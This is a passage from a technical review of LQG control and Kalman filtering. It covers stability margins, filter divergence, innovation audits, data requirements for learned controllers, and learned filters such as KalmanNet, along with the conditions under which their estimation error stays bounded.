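The loop is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part:

$$\lambda^4 + (f + d - 4)\lambda^3 + \big[(f-2)(d-2) + 2\big]\lambda^2 + \big[f + d - 4 + 2(m-1)fd\big]\lambda + 1 + (1 - m)fd$$

A polynomial that starts with $\lambda^4$ can have all its roots in the left half-plane only if all its coefficients are positive. The constant term is positive only while $m < 1 + 1/(fd)$. With $q = s = 60$, both gains are 10 and the constant term is $101 - 100\,m$. It reaches zero when $m$ has risen by 1%, and any further rise makes the loop unstable. The full stability test gives a lower limit on $m$ of about 0.93. Smaller weights don't help much, because $f$ and $d$ always exceed 4 and the loop can therefore never tolerate a rise of more than 6.25%.

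The problem comes from the filter. If sensors measured both states exactly, the same feedback gain would stabilise the plant for every $m$ above 0.2. More generally, according to Safonov and Fan, work from 1975 and 1976 proved that optimal state feedback in continuous time tolerates halving the gain, or increasing it by any amount, in all control channels at once, provided the cost weights each command separately. These proofs do not apply when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

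A short test could miss the instability. At $m = 1.02$, a deviation takes about 16 time units to double, compared with less than one in the uncontrolled plant. An engineer might see this as a slow drift and attribute it to the sensor.

Doyle's plant is contrived, but digital controllers and stable plants can have the same problem. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) give a discrete-time version of his example in which the gain margin can shrink to zero even when the optimal controller measures the state exactly. They find a similar sensitivity in a plant that is stable without control. In their examples, the loop becomes more fragile as the sensor noise and the control penalty both shrink, because the optimal controller becomes very aggressive. The same sensitivity increases the data needed to learn a good controller.

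### Filter divergence

A filter's estimates can also be poor even when its computed error covariance is small. Anderson and Moore call it *divergence* when the computed covariance stays bounded but the actual error becomes very large relative to it or grows without limit.

In their example, the designer models the state as a constant, so the gain falls towards zero, as it did when the wind was modelled as a constant. But the true state is a random walk with independent steps. If the steps and the sensor noise both have variance one, the filter calculates an error standard deviation of about 0.06 after 300 readings, when the actual figure is about 10. An unmodelled constant push on the state has a similar effect.

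Overstating the noise is safer than understating it. Anderson and Moore show that if the entered covariances are at least as large as the true ones, and the rest of the model is right, the actual error covariance never exceeds the reported one. In the example plant, the true disturbance variance is 1. If 4 is entered, the filter reports an error variance of 5.21 and the actual value is 2.09. If 0.25 is entered, it reports 0.95 and the actual value is 2.16. Accuracy suffers about equally in the two cases, but the reported variance is a safe bound on the actual error variance only in the first.

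Anderson and Moore therefore list adding process noise among the remedies for divergence, along with giving recent readings more weight and setting a minimum gain. None of these is certain to work. Fitzgerald (1971) found in *Divergence of the Kalman filter* that assuming more process noise may or may not correct the problem.

Errors in $A$ are harder to guard against because they let the state feed into the estimation error. Anderson and Moore conclude that guaranteeing a bounded error when any parameter may be wrong almost always requires a plant that is stable by itself. Neither the example plant nor a drone is stable by itself. For such plants, the filter's error stays bounded only if the controller keeps the state bounded, so testing the filter alone can't establish that it is safe.

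### The extended Kalman filter's local guarantee

For the extended Kalman filter, the theorems are weaker still. Its linear approximation leaves a remainder that grows roughly with the square of the estimation error. In simplified form, the size of the error obeys

$$|e_{t+1}| \le \alpha\,|e_t| + \kappa\,|e_t|^2 + \delta$$

where $\alpha < 1$ is the rate at which the linearised filter shrinks errors, $\kappa$ measures the curvature of the plant and sensors, and $\delta$ bounds the noise at each step. Without noise, this inequality guarantees shrinkage only for errors below $(1-\alpha)/\kappa$. With noise, it keeps the error in a bounded range only if $\delta$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^2/(4\kappa)$ and the initial error is small enough. Gaussian noise can eventually push the error past any threshold.

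Reif, Günther and colleagues (1999), in *Stochastic stability of the discrete-time extended Kalman filter*, proved that the filter's estimation error stays bounded if the plant satisfies an observability condition and both the initial error and the noise are small enough. Karvonen and Sarkka (2016) call such assumptions regrettably restrictive and rarely verifiable, and say that in practice an engineer can assess stability only after running the filter. A newer theorem by Mbouandi Njiasse, Ouabo Kamkumo and Wunderlich (2025), in *Convergence of the extended Kalman filter with small and state-dependent noise*, still requires small noise and nearly linear equations. Their motivating example, an epidemic model, meets the technical conditions only after they hold the share of susceptible people constant over short intervals.

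These conditions are sufficient but often stricter than necessary. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) cites a case where the filter stayed stable for errors much larger than the proven bound. An existing loop can therefore have a good flight record even if almost no theorem covers those flights.

But large initial errors can cause failures. For example, a drone might be hovering five metres west of a radio beacon that measures only distance, while the filter's estimate places it five metres east. The predicted distance equals the measured one, so the innovations average zero and the filter never corrects the estimate, yet its reported uncertainty falls with every reading. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes a more general version of this fault. The filter uses approximations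 made around the predicted state to compute how much an update helps. If those approximations are poor, the update can make the estimate worse while the reported uncertainty shrinks, which weakens later corrections. The paper proposes recomputing the approximations around the updated state and withdrawing the update if it didn't help.

### Auditing the loop

An audit can start by checking the size and whiteness of the innovations in flight logs. To check size, the engineer divides each squared innovation by its predicted variance and averages the results, which should give about 1 if the model is right. With several sensors, the engineer instead averages $\nu^\top S_\nu^{-1}\nu$, where $\nu$ is the innovation vector and $S_\nu$ its predicted covariance, and the result should equal the number of sensor channels. To check whiteness, the engineer computes the correlation between innovations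 one or more steps apart, which should be near zero.

For the example plant under LQG control, the two tests give these long-run results:

| Values in the filter | Predicted innovation variance | Actual variance | Ratio | Correlation at one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2.95 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disturbance variance 0.01, true value 1 | 1.47 | 4.43 | 3.01 | 0.54 |
| Disturbance variance 4, true value 1 | 6.21 | 3.09 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
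| Both noise variances 4, true values 1 | 11.81 | 2.95 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Input gain 1, true value 0.6 | 2.95 | 3.86 | 1.31 | 0.21 |

With 200 readings and a correct model, the ratio should fall between about 0.8 and 1.2, and the correlation within 0.14 of zero, in roughly 95% of logs. All four errors would therefore tend to show up in a log of that length. The engineer needs both tests. When both noise variances are too large by the same factor, the gain is still optimal and the innovations are still white, so the error shows up only in the ratio.

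Anderson and Moore prove that, for Gaussian readings with mean zero, a predictor that uses only past readings is optimal if and only if its errors are white with mean zero, provided the readings can be reconstructed from those errors. The proof doesn't require a linear predictor, so this whiteness test also works for a recurrent network that predicts the next reading. When only the filter's gain is wrong, checking as many time lags as the plant has states is enough. The same statistics can later serve as a live monitor.

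Innovation tests don't measure stability margins. When $m$ is exactly 1, Doyle's loop passes both tests perfectly, even though it is only 1% away from instability. The engineer has to compute the margins separately, by varying the gain and delay of every actuator and sensor in the model and checking the closed-loop eigenvalues. Varying one channel at a time is not enough, and Safonov and Fan describe a 1979 example, also by Doyle, that demonstrated the pitfalls of checking loops individually. The standard measure for simultaneous errors is now the structured singular value, whose reciprocal is the size of the smallest combination of errors that destabilises the loop.

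To measure how much a parameter error degrades performance when the loop remains stable, Anderson and Moore recommend combining the true plant and the designed filter in one set of equations and computing the actual error covariance. Adding the feedback law to those equations also gives the average cost, including the 12.1 for the weakened actuator.

The audit ends with a list of the assumptions that fail, and it is easy to leave some out. In Greenberg and colleagues' radar problem, the targets turn, which breaks the filter's constant-velocity model. They also fly mostly horizontally, which the filter's initial covariance doesn't reflect. The radar noise is independent and identically distributed in range and angle, but not in the Cartesian coordinates the filter uses. The matrix $C$ also depends on the target's unknown position. When Greenberg and colleagues removed every violation except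 this last one, the standard way of setting the covariances was still suboptimal.

For a control loop, the list should also include actuator saturation, which means the filter receives a command that the plant did not carry out. For each failed assumption, the engineer records which original guarantees remain. If $A$, $B$ or $C$ is wrong, stability is guaranteed only for errors within the loop's stability margins.

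### Robustness and its price

If the audit finds small margins, the engineer can often increase them without a neural network. One method, *loop transfer recovery*, adds a fictitious disturbance at the plant's input when computing the Kalman gain. An error in $m$ also enters the plant's equations at the input, so the resulting filter corrects for it more strongly. If the plant has no *unstable zeros* (which make its output first move in the wrong direction), the margins approach those of state feedback as the fictitious disturbance grows.

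On Doyle's plant with $q = s = 60$, a fictitious disturbance of intensity 1,000 widens the permitted range of $m$ from 0.93–1.01 to 0.56–1.24. It also raises the average cost on the exact model from 8,000 to about 27,100, because the larger filter gains let more sensor noise through to the actuator. Lee and colleagues also find that fictitious noise restores robustness but worsens performance on the original objective.

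*H-infinity filtering* drops the noise statistics and minimises a gain bound, a number that limits how much a system can amplify the energy of its input signal. Here the input is the disturbance and sensor noise together, and the output is the estimation error. For a constant gain $L$ between 0.2 and 1.2 on the example plant, the error energy is at most

$$\frac{1 + L^2}{(L - 0.2)^2}$$

times the noise energy, if the initial error is zero. The Kalman gain of 0.794 gives 4.63. The best constant gain is 1.2, which gives 2.44 and holds for every disturbance of finite energy, whatever its distribution. With white noise of variance one, however, the error variance rises from 1.95 to 2.44, and the LQG cost from 5.58 to 6.49, or 16%.

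That filter limits the effect of disturbances but does not necessarily make the loop tolerate errors in the plant model. With the original feedback gain, it shifts the permitted range of the input gain from 0.44–2.33 to 0.38–2.05, so the loop tolerates a weaker actuator than before but a smaller increase in gain. To protect against a particular model error, an engineer has to include that error in the design of the whole controller, which H-infinity control also allows.

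Lee and colleagues point out that certain ill-conditioned plants, and some with unstable zeros, are not robust under any controller. A recurrent network with the same sensors and actuators has the same limit, so the remedy is to change the hardware.

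## Estimating how much data a near-optimal replacement needs

Recomputing the controller for the weakened actuator lowered the example plant's cost from 12.1 to 7.74, but that calculation treated the new input gain as known. In practice, the engineer has to estimate the gain from logged readings. Training a network on the same logs presents the same problem, even if the network never stores the gain as a number.

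Lee and colleagues prove a lower limit on the excess cost of a controller learned from a fixed set of logs. They assume a linear plant with Gaussian noise and matrices that depend on an unknown parameter vector $\theta$. The logs contain $N$ separate runs of $T$ steps each. The limit holds for any algorithm that turns these logs into a linear controller, which then runs without further learning.

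### Sensitivity and information

The limit combines two quantities. Let $J(K_{\tilde\theta}, \theta)$ be the average cost when the LQG controller designed for $\tilde\theta$ runs on a plant whose true parameter is $\theta$. This cost is lowest at $\tilde\theta = \theta$, so its first derivative there is zero, and a small error $\delta$ in the parameter adds about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where

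$$H = \nabla^2_{\tilde\theta}\,J(K_{\tilde\theta},\theta)\Big|_{\tilde\theta=\theta}$$

is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. A large $H$ means that small modelling errors are expensive.

The *Fisher information* $FI$ measures how sharply one run distinguishes neighbouring values of $\theta$:

$$FI = E\left[\nabla^2_\theta\left(\tfrac12\sum_{t}\nu_t(\theta)^\top S_\nu(\theta)^{-1}\nu_t(\theta) + \tfrac{T}{2}\log|S_\nu(\theta)|\right)\right]$$

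Here $\nu_t(\theta)$ is the innovation of a Kalman filter designed for $\theta$, and $S_\nu(\theta)$ is its predicted covariance. The data are informative about $\theta$ if a small error in $\theta$ makes the innovations noticeably worse. When the number of runs $N$ is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate of $\theta$ has an error covariance of about $FI^{-1}/N$.

Once $N$ is large enough, the theorem states that

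$$\text{worst-case expected excess cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\,FI^{-1})}{4N}$$

The worst case is over plants in a small neighbourhood of $\theta$, because an algorithm judged only on $\theta$ could ignore the data, always return the controller for $\theta$, and score perfectly. The required $N$ depends on the plant and the experiment, and Lee and colleagues do not give a tight value. With less data than that, a fixed robust controller may do as well as a learned one.

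The only unknown in the weakened example plant is the input gain, whose true value is 0.6. The formulas give $H = 57.4$, so misjudging the gain by 0.1 adds about 0.29 to the cost. Logs from the existing, badly matched loop carry 1.92 units of information per reading. After 200 readings, the best estimate of the gain has a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the lower limit on excess cost is 0.037.

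### Why identifying the model is hard to beat

The classical method estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood and then solves the two Riccati equations as if the estimate were exact, an approach called *certainty equivalence*. If the resulting controller stabilises the plant, averaging $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ over the estimation error gives an expected excess cost of $\operatorname{tr}(H\,FI^{-1})/(2N)$ for large $N$, only twice the lower limit. On the weakened plant, the excess is about 0.075 after 200 readings, for a total cost of about 7.8. Collecting those readings takes ten seconds at 20 per second.

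The proof of the limit shows why other algorithms cannot do much better. Each linear controller that stabilises a given plant corresponds to a stable transfer function, its *Youla parameter*, and the excess cost is quadratic in this parameter. Choosing a good controller from data therefore amounts to estimating a smooth function of $\theta$, and a Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound limits the accuracy of any such estimate.

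This weakens the case for *model-free* training, which adjusts a controller's parameters using measured costs, without fitting a model. If the plant is close to linear, such training can save at most about half the data, and isn't guaranteed to save any. The same limit applies to training in a simulator whose parameters came from the plant's logs, because the whole process from logs to trained controller counts as one algorithm under the theorem.

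*Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* (2025) supports the same conclusion for plants with a fully measured state. It directly compares Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the long-run cost of each action, with identification followed by LQG design. It shows that the latter reaches the Cramér–Rao bound as data accumulate and needs less computation, with 34.67 multiplications per sample in the smallest case against 86.33 for Q-learning.

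Model-free methods have some practical advantages over model-based ones. *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) notes that model-based methods must collect many interactions before the controller starts to improve, and must do substantial computation between improvements. But it adds that some model-free methods with strong guarantees have the same drawbacks.

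A more serious objection is that the model structure may be wrong. *Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that model-free policy gradient is more robust in this case because it assumes nothing about the dynamics. Lee and colleagues give an example where the engineer fixes one entry of $B$ at a value that is wrong by $\varepsilon$ and estimates another. The estimate converges to the truth, but an excess cost proportional to $\varepsilon^2 H$ remains however much data the engineer collects. The innovation tests from the audit can expose many such errors, so the engineer should run them on the identified model before relying on it.

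The factor of two does not apply to nonlinear plants. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) covers a much wider class of plants, but its bounds on the lost performance depend on how good the state estimates are.

### Plants that need far more data

The weakened plant is an easy case. Lee and colleagues construct harder ones, starting with their version of Doyle's example:

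$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 2\end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0\\ \theta\end{bmatrix},\quad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\end{bmatrix},\quad Q = \Sigma_w = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{bmatrix},\quad R = \Sigma_v = \sigma$$

The true $\theta$ is 1. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $H$ grows as $2048\,\sigma^{-3/2}$, while the optimal cost and the information per run both approach constants. Cutting $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes the optimal cost but raises $H$ from about two million to two billion, so the engineer needs a thousand times as much data for the same excess cost.

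The cause is an interaction between the filter and the feedback law. For small $\sigma$, each has one mode that decays by a fraction of only about $\sqrt\sigma$ per step. Noise driving one such mode gives it a variance proportional to $\sigma^{-1/2}$. An error in $\theta$ lets the first slow mode drive the second, whose variance then grows as $\sigma^{-3/2}$. When the sensors measure the state exactly, no filter is needed and $H$ grows only as about $9/\sqrt\sigma$, so the same hundredfold cut in $\sigma$ multiplies it by ten. In the variant that is stable without control, $H$ is far smaller than in the unstable plant but grows at the same rate, as $2.53\,\sigma^{-3/2}$.

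A plant with an unstable zero can also need a lot of data, but for a different reason. In the second example, the plant has two poles at 1 and a zero at $1+\xi$. As $\xi$ shrinks, one of the plant's modes becomes nearly unobservable. $H$ grows at least as fast as $\xi^{-7}$, but the information and the optimal cost grow no faster than $\xi^{-3}$. For small $\xi$, halving $\xi$ therefore multiplies the excess cost by about 16 or more for the same amount of data, and at least doubles the ratio of excess cost to optimal cost.

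Sensor design can also reduce the information each step provides. In one plant whose sensor reads $x_1 + s\,x_2$ plus noise, the optimal cost approaches 28 as $s$ grows, while $H$ rises as $86s$ and the information per step falls as $18.6/s^2$. Doubling $s$ therefore requires eight times as much data. Adding strong random commands during the experiment, with a standard deviation of 100, raises the information almost a thousandfold, but the information still falls as $1/s^2$.

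With different disturbances, the same sensor involves a trade-off. Between $s = 0$ and $s = 3$, a larger $s$ lowers both the optimal cost and $H$, but estimating $\theta$ takes more readings. Lee and colleagues choose $s$ to minimise the optimal cost plus $\operatorname{tr}(H\,FI^{-1})/N$, and the best value rises with the amount of data. So a team with ten test flights may want a different sensor from a team with a thousand. The calculation depends on $\theta$, which is unknown, so they suggest using the worst value in a plausible range.

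Logs from normal operation are the easiest data to collect, but they may lack information the design needs. Suppose sensors measure the example plant's state exactly and the controller applies $u = -0.794\,x$. From the logs, one can then learn only the closed-loop factor, 0.406. A plant with $A = 1.2$ and an input gain of 1 produces the same logs as one with $A = 0.803$ and an input gain of 0.5. The first is unstable without control and the second is stable, and their optimal feedback gains are 0.79 and 0.50. No amount of such data can distinguish the two plants. Adding random commands of variance one to the control input would distinguish them, but it would also add 2.95 to the cost per step on the first plant during the test.

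### How far the limit covers a recurrent network

The theorem covers only linear controllers with fixed parameters, so it does not apply to nonlinear recurrent networks or to controllers that keep adapting in use.

Lee and colleagues remark that *history stacking*, which means feeding the last several measurements to the controller together, cannot avoid the difficulty. Stacking gives the controller memory but adds no data to the logs. For a linear controller, their remark follows directly from the theorem, because a weighted sum of past measurements is a linear dynamic controller.

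A nonlinear network could also infer $\theta$ from its recent inputs and adapt to it, as the quadrotor policy of Eschmann and colleagues does when it identifies its aircraft in flight. But if the network uses only a short window of readings, this adds little once the logs are long. On the weakened plant, a window of 50 readings holds about 96 units of information about the gain, while 10,000 logged readings hold about 19,200. The remark should therefore hold approximately for networks with short memories, although nobody has proved this.

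This limit does not carry over to a network that accumulates evidence throughout a run, since such a network could in principle reduce its average excess cost to zero. A different limit applies to controllers that learn while operating. In *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, Ziemann and Sandberg (2022) prove lower bounds on *regret*, the total extra cost over $T$ steps compared with the optimal controller. These bounds grow as $\sqrt T$, including for a class of partially observed plants, so the average excess cost falls no faster than $1/\sqrt T$. Poor observability again makes learning harder.

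Some experimental evidence supports applying these ideas to neural networks. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 study that used reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart from partial observations. Learning needed many samples on the versions of the task that robust control theory predicts to be fragile.

### Learning the filter, or a state of its own

If the engineer wants to replace only the filter, the data must also be enough to determine the state. In *Online Learning of Kalman Filtering*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a linear filter on a sliding window of past readings, updating its weights by gradient descent as each reading arrives. They define regret as the filter's total squared error over $T$ readings minus the Kalman filter's. When the filter predicts the next reading, regret grows only as $\log^4 T$. When the task is to estimate the state from readings alone, they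 prove that every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to $T$ on some plant, even among stable plants with a single state variable.

Different plants can produce identical readings. For example, doubling every state value and halving the sensor's sensitivity leaves the logged readings the same, so the logs can't be used to determine the scale of the state. A learned filter may therefore predict readings almost perfectly and still give the feedback law the wrong height.

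Occasional access to a better sensor solves the problem. Ye and colleagues divide the run into blocks of $\tau$ steps and take one noisy measurement of the full state at a random time in each block. The regret then grows roughly as $\tau + \sqrt T$, so it stays near the $\sqrt T$ rate with a thousand such measurements over a million steps. For a drone, a motion-capture system in a laboratory could supply these measurements. The results extend to unstable plants that an existing controller already stabilises. However, they don't show how long a test should be, because, ignoring constants, $\log^4 T$ is larger than $\sqrt T$ until $T$ reaches about 200 billion.

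A network that replaces the whole controller doesn't need the physical state and can instead learn an internal state useful for predicting cost. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, prove that this works for LQG problems, with an excess cost that falls as $1/T$ over a single run. Ordinary identification achieves the same rate, but the cost-driven method scales worse with the plant's dimensions and needs more data before the guarantee applies. Each step supplies a single cost, which is quadratic in the history, whereas a sensor reading is linear in it. With 20 past readings and 20 past commands, the quadratic fit has 820 coefficients and a linear fit has 40 per sensor. The proof also assumes a plant that is stable without control, which excludes the example plant and the drone.

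For unstable plants, the choice of training objective can matter more than the amount of data. In *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026) trained compressed models of a simulated 20-section flexible arm on 2,000 two-second runs. One model, trained only to predict its own compressed state, lost the arm's single unstable mode, and the controller designed from it let the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. Another was trained to reconstruct the full state over many steps, and its controller returned the arm upright. For linear plants with a fully measured state, they prove that the first objective always has optimal solutions from which no controller can stabilise the plant.

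### Collect more data, redesign or keep the loop

The engineer can estimate the excess cost, $\operatorname{tr}(H\,FI^{-1})/(2N)$, before any training, using the existing model and several plausible values of $\theta$. Lee and colleagues have published code that evaluates the difficulty of a given plant. The engineer can then compare the predicted excess cost with the possible saving, which is the existing loop's cost on the real plant minus the optimal cost there. For the weakened actuator, the possible saving is 4.4 and the predicted excess cost after 200 readings is 0.075, so the logs are sufficient. They are also sufficient to identify the plant and design a new LQG controller, so a network would need some other advantage, such as better handling of nonlinearity or non-Gaussian noise.

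The estimate must also be accurate enough to keep the loop stable. Doyle's plant becomes unstable if the input gain rises by more than about 1%, so keeping three standard deviations of estimation error within that margin takes about 90,000 units of information about the gain. The example plant has much wider margins, so this requirement is easy to meet there.

If the predicted excess cost is too high but a feasible test would lower it, the engineer should collect more data, using test commands that excite the parameters to which the cost is most sensitive. If the required test is far too long because $H$ is very large or the readings carry almost no information, moving a sensor or changing an actuator is likely to help more than further flights. If the hardware is fixed and the predicted excess cost exceeds the saving, the engineer should keep the existing loop.

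## Replacing only the filter with a recurrent estimator

If a network still looks worthwhile after that comparison, the smallest change is to learn only the filter's gain and keep the plant model and the feedback law. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that most later learned filters extend.

### A learned gain inside the filter

KalmanNet predicts the state, $\hat x_{t|t-1}$, and the next reading, $\hat y_{t|t-1}$, as an extended Kalman filter does. It then corrects the estimate:

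$$\hat x_{t|t} = \hat x_{t|t-1} + G_t\,(y_t - \hat y_{t|t-1})$$

KalmanNet computes the gain $G_t$ with a recurrent network instead of the Riccati equation. On a linear plant, this gain corresponds to $L_t = AG_t$ in the earlier equations. The network's inputs are differences, such as the innovation, the change between the last two readings, and the previous correction. Differencing removes most of the predictable motion, so the inputs depend mainly on the noise, which the network must gauge to compute a gain. KalmanNet has no covariance matrix, so the network's memory must hold equivalent information.

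Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the corrected estimate and the true state. The true states can come from extra sensors fitted for the test or from a slower offline algorithm. Training doesn't need examples of correct gains, because the innovation and the true state determine how the squared error changes with the gain.

KalmanNet nearly matched the Kalman filter on a linear plant with Gaussian noise, where no estimator can do better than the Kalman filter. Revach and colleagues trained it on 20-step runs of a two-state plant and tested it on 200-step runs. Its mean squared error was −21.90 dB, compared with −21.91 dB for the exact Kalman filter (a difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten). A plain recurrent network that mapped readings directly to estimates did almost as well over 20 steps, but over 200 steps its mean squared error rose from 0.008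 to about 650,000. The Kalman structure may not be the only reason KalmanNet avoided this failure. Another network, which used the plant model but estimated the correction directly, also failed on the long runs, but reached −21.88 dB once it received differences as inputs.

KalmanNet's advantage appears when the model is wrong. In one test on a chaotic three-state system, the sensors were misaligned by one degree. At the lowest noise level, KalmanNet's mean squared error was about 35 times smaller than that of an extended Kalman filter with the same misalignment. It was still about four times larger than that of a correctly aligned filter. Revach and colleagues tuned the classical filters' covariances, usually by grid search, so this comparison largely avoids the flaw that Greenberg and colleagues found elsewhere. But an engineer could also correct the model. In a linear test with misaligned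 sensors, KalmanNet reached the minimum error only after Revach and colleagues estimated the sensor matrix from data.

### Learned error covariances

The original KalmanNet outputs no uncertainty estimate. One later method recovers the error covariance from the learned gain, but it works only if the sensors measure at least as many independent quantities as there are states. This excludes a plant whose sensor measures position but not velocity.

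Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, remove that restriction with a second network. They start from Joseph's formula, which gives the error covariance for any gain, optimal or not:

$$P_t = (I - G_tC)(AP_{t-1}A^\top + \Sigma_w)(I - G_tC)^\top + G_t\Sigma_vG_t^\top$$

The part that contains $P_{t-1}$ needs only the plant model and the gain, so the filter computes it directly. The second network estimates the rest, which depends on the unknown noise covariances. It outputs a triangular matrix, and multiplying this by its transpose gives an estimate that can't imply a negative variance. Both networks train on the loss $e_t^\top P_t^{-1}e_t + \log\det P_t$. The first term penalises a covariance that is too small for the actual error, and the second penalises one that is too large. Joseph's formula is exact when the gain doesn't depend on the current noise. A network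 that takes the current innovation as input violates this condition, so the computed covariance is an approximation that training has to correct.

Mortada and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object with nearly constant velocity and a position sensor whose noise variance switched at random between two levels, one ten times the other. They trained it on 1,000 runs of 150 steps. For most noise levels, its mean squared error was about 1 dB, or 20%, below that of a Kalman filter that used the average noise variance. The method can outperform that filter because the noise is not Gaussian. A Kalman filter that received the true variance at every step was even more accurate.

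If the covariances are accurate, $e_t^\top P_t^{-1}e_t$ should average to the number of states, here two. The average was between 1.9 and 2.2 for Recursive KalmanNet. For Cholesky-KalmanNet, an earlier successor to KalmanNet, it was between 3.2 and 27, so its covariances understated its errors, sometimes severely.

These results came from test noise of the same kind as the training noise. A follow-up with the same main title, *Recursive KalmanNet* (Falcon, Mortada and colleagues, 2025), also tested networks on noise unlike their training noise. In every test run, the standard deviation of the sensor noise jumped from 0.35 to 1.75 at step 75. One network had trained on the same jump, and two only on runs with a constant noise level.

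| Estimator | Mean squared error, step 70 (dB) | Normalised error, step 70 | Mean squared error, step 80 (dB) | Normalised error, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter, true noise | −14 | 2.1 | −9.7 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter, fixed noise of 1 | −12 | 1.1 | −4.9 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on the jump | −14 | 1.9 | −8.1 | 2.1 |
| Network trained on constant 0.6 or 1.5 | −14 | 1.4 | −4.2 | 3.3 |
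| Network trained on constant 0.19 or 1.91 | −14 | 3.2 | −4.3 | 2.8 |

Before the jump, all three networks were as accurate as the best filter, but the two with unfamiliar noise gave incorrect uncertainty estimates. Falcon and colleagues conclude that these two networks keep a similar accuracy and that only their covariance stops matching their error. Five steps after the jump, however, the two networks' mean squared error was about 2.4 times that of the third network.

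Software uses the covariance to reject bad readings, as ArduPilot's filter does, and also to weight one sensor against another and decide how much risk to take. A normalised error of 3.2 instead of 2 means the true squared errors are about 1.6 times as large as reported. If the predicted innovation variance is too small by the same factor, a test meant to reject readings beyond three standard deviations will reject 1.8% of good readings instead of 0.27%. Each rejection leaves the estimate uncorrected, so the next innovation tends to be larger and more likely to fail the test. An overstated covariance lets bad readings through.

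The latest design, *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026), stays closer to the classical filter. It starts from the unscented Kalman filter, which passes a small set of sample points through the nonlinear equations instead of linearising them. One recurrent network adjusts the noise covariances within set limits, and another adds a bounded correction to the computed gain. In three simulated systems, its root-mean-square error was 26% to 50% lower than the plain unscented filter's. On 11 recorded drone flights, with each flight in turn held out of training, mean position error fell by 22% and mean velocity error by 34%. Its covariances were also the best calibrated of the filters compared. But the held-out flights came from the same dataset as the training flights, so they don't test calibration under the kind of change in noise that Falcon and colleagues introduced.

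### What keeps the estimation error stable

None of these training objectives prevents the network from choosing a destabilising gain. On the example plant, each step multiplies the estimation error by $1.2 - L_t$, so any gain between 0.2 and 2.2 shrinks an existing error. If unfamiliar data lead the network to keep outputting a gain of 0.1, the error grows by 10% per step, or about tenfold in 24 steps. A few such steps do little harm, because one step at the Kalman gain of 0.794 undoes about nine steps of this growth.

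A long lapse is possible because large innovations have two explanations. If the sensor has become noisy, the gain should fall, but if the estimate is wrong, the gain should usually rise. A network trained mostly on noisy sensors could respond to a growing estimation error by lowering the gain, which would make the error grow further.

The engineer can rule this out by passing the network's output through a function that limits its range. Keeping the output within 0.5 of 0.794 holds the multiplier between −0.09 and 0.91 for every input and set of weights.

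With several states, it is not enough that each gain gives a stable error matrix. Take the position–velocity model that Mortada and colleagues used, with a time step of one. After each correction, the new error is the old one multiplied by $M(G) = (I - GC)A$, plus noise. The gains $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 2.4)$ give

$$M_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9\\ -0.1 & 0.9\end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9\\ -2.4 & -1.4\end{bmatrix}$$

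Both matrices have eigenvalues of absolute value 0.95, so the error decays to zero if either gain is held constant. But $M_2M_1$ has an eigenvalue of −2.36, so a network that alternates between the two gains can multiply the error by more than 5,000 in 20 steps. Each matrix alone shrinks the error in the long run but temporarily stretches it in some directions, and the other matrix can turn the stretched error back into a direction in which it grows again.

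A common Lyapunov function excludes this. The engineer looks for one positive definite matrix $P$ and one number $\rho < 1$ such that

$$M(G)^\top P\,M(G) \preceq \rho^2 P$$

for every gain the network can output. The quantity $e^\top Pe$ then falls at every step, in whatever order the gains occur. If each entry of the gain has a lower and an upper limit, it is enough to check the corners of the permitted box, because $M$ is linear in $G$ apart from a constant. For the position–velocity model, the function $1.5e_1^2 - 0.5e_1e_2 + 4.2e_2^2$ passes at all four corners when the position gain lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the velocity gain between 0.1 and 0.3.

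With such limits, the mean squared error stays bounded under noise of finite variance, even when the gain depends on that noise. The limits may exclude the best gain for some conditions, so guaranteeing this bound may reduce accuracy. The proof also requires a linear plant and exact $A$ and $C$. A limit like Ko and Shafieezadeh's supports such a proof only if the whole range of gains it permits passes the test.

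### Proofs for estimators without a plant model

An estimator that learns the whole update rule needs a different argument. Kaur, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Jordan Recurrent Neural Network Estimator*, use a network whose only memory is its previous estimate:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = W_a\,\sigma(W_y y_{t+1} + W_x\hat x_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the $W$ matrices are trained. In the more common Elman network, the memory is a hidden layer with no direct relation to the state. The Jordan form lets us write the next estimation error as a function of only the current error and state.

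The state appears in that function because the network contains no exact copy of the plant. Kaur and colleagues therefore treat the state as a disturbance acting on the error, and look for *input-to-state stability*:

$$|e_t| \le \beta(|e_0|, t) + \gamma\big(\max_{s\le t}|x_s|\big)$$

The first term fades with time, and the second limits how much error the state can cause. They prove that if this holds and the plant, without noise, returns to its operating point from every initial state, then the error also goes to zero.

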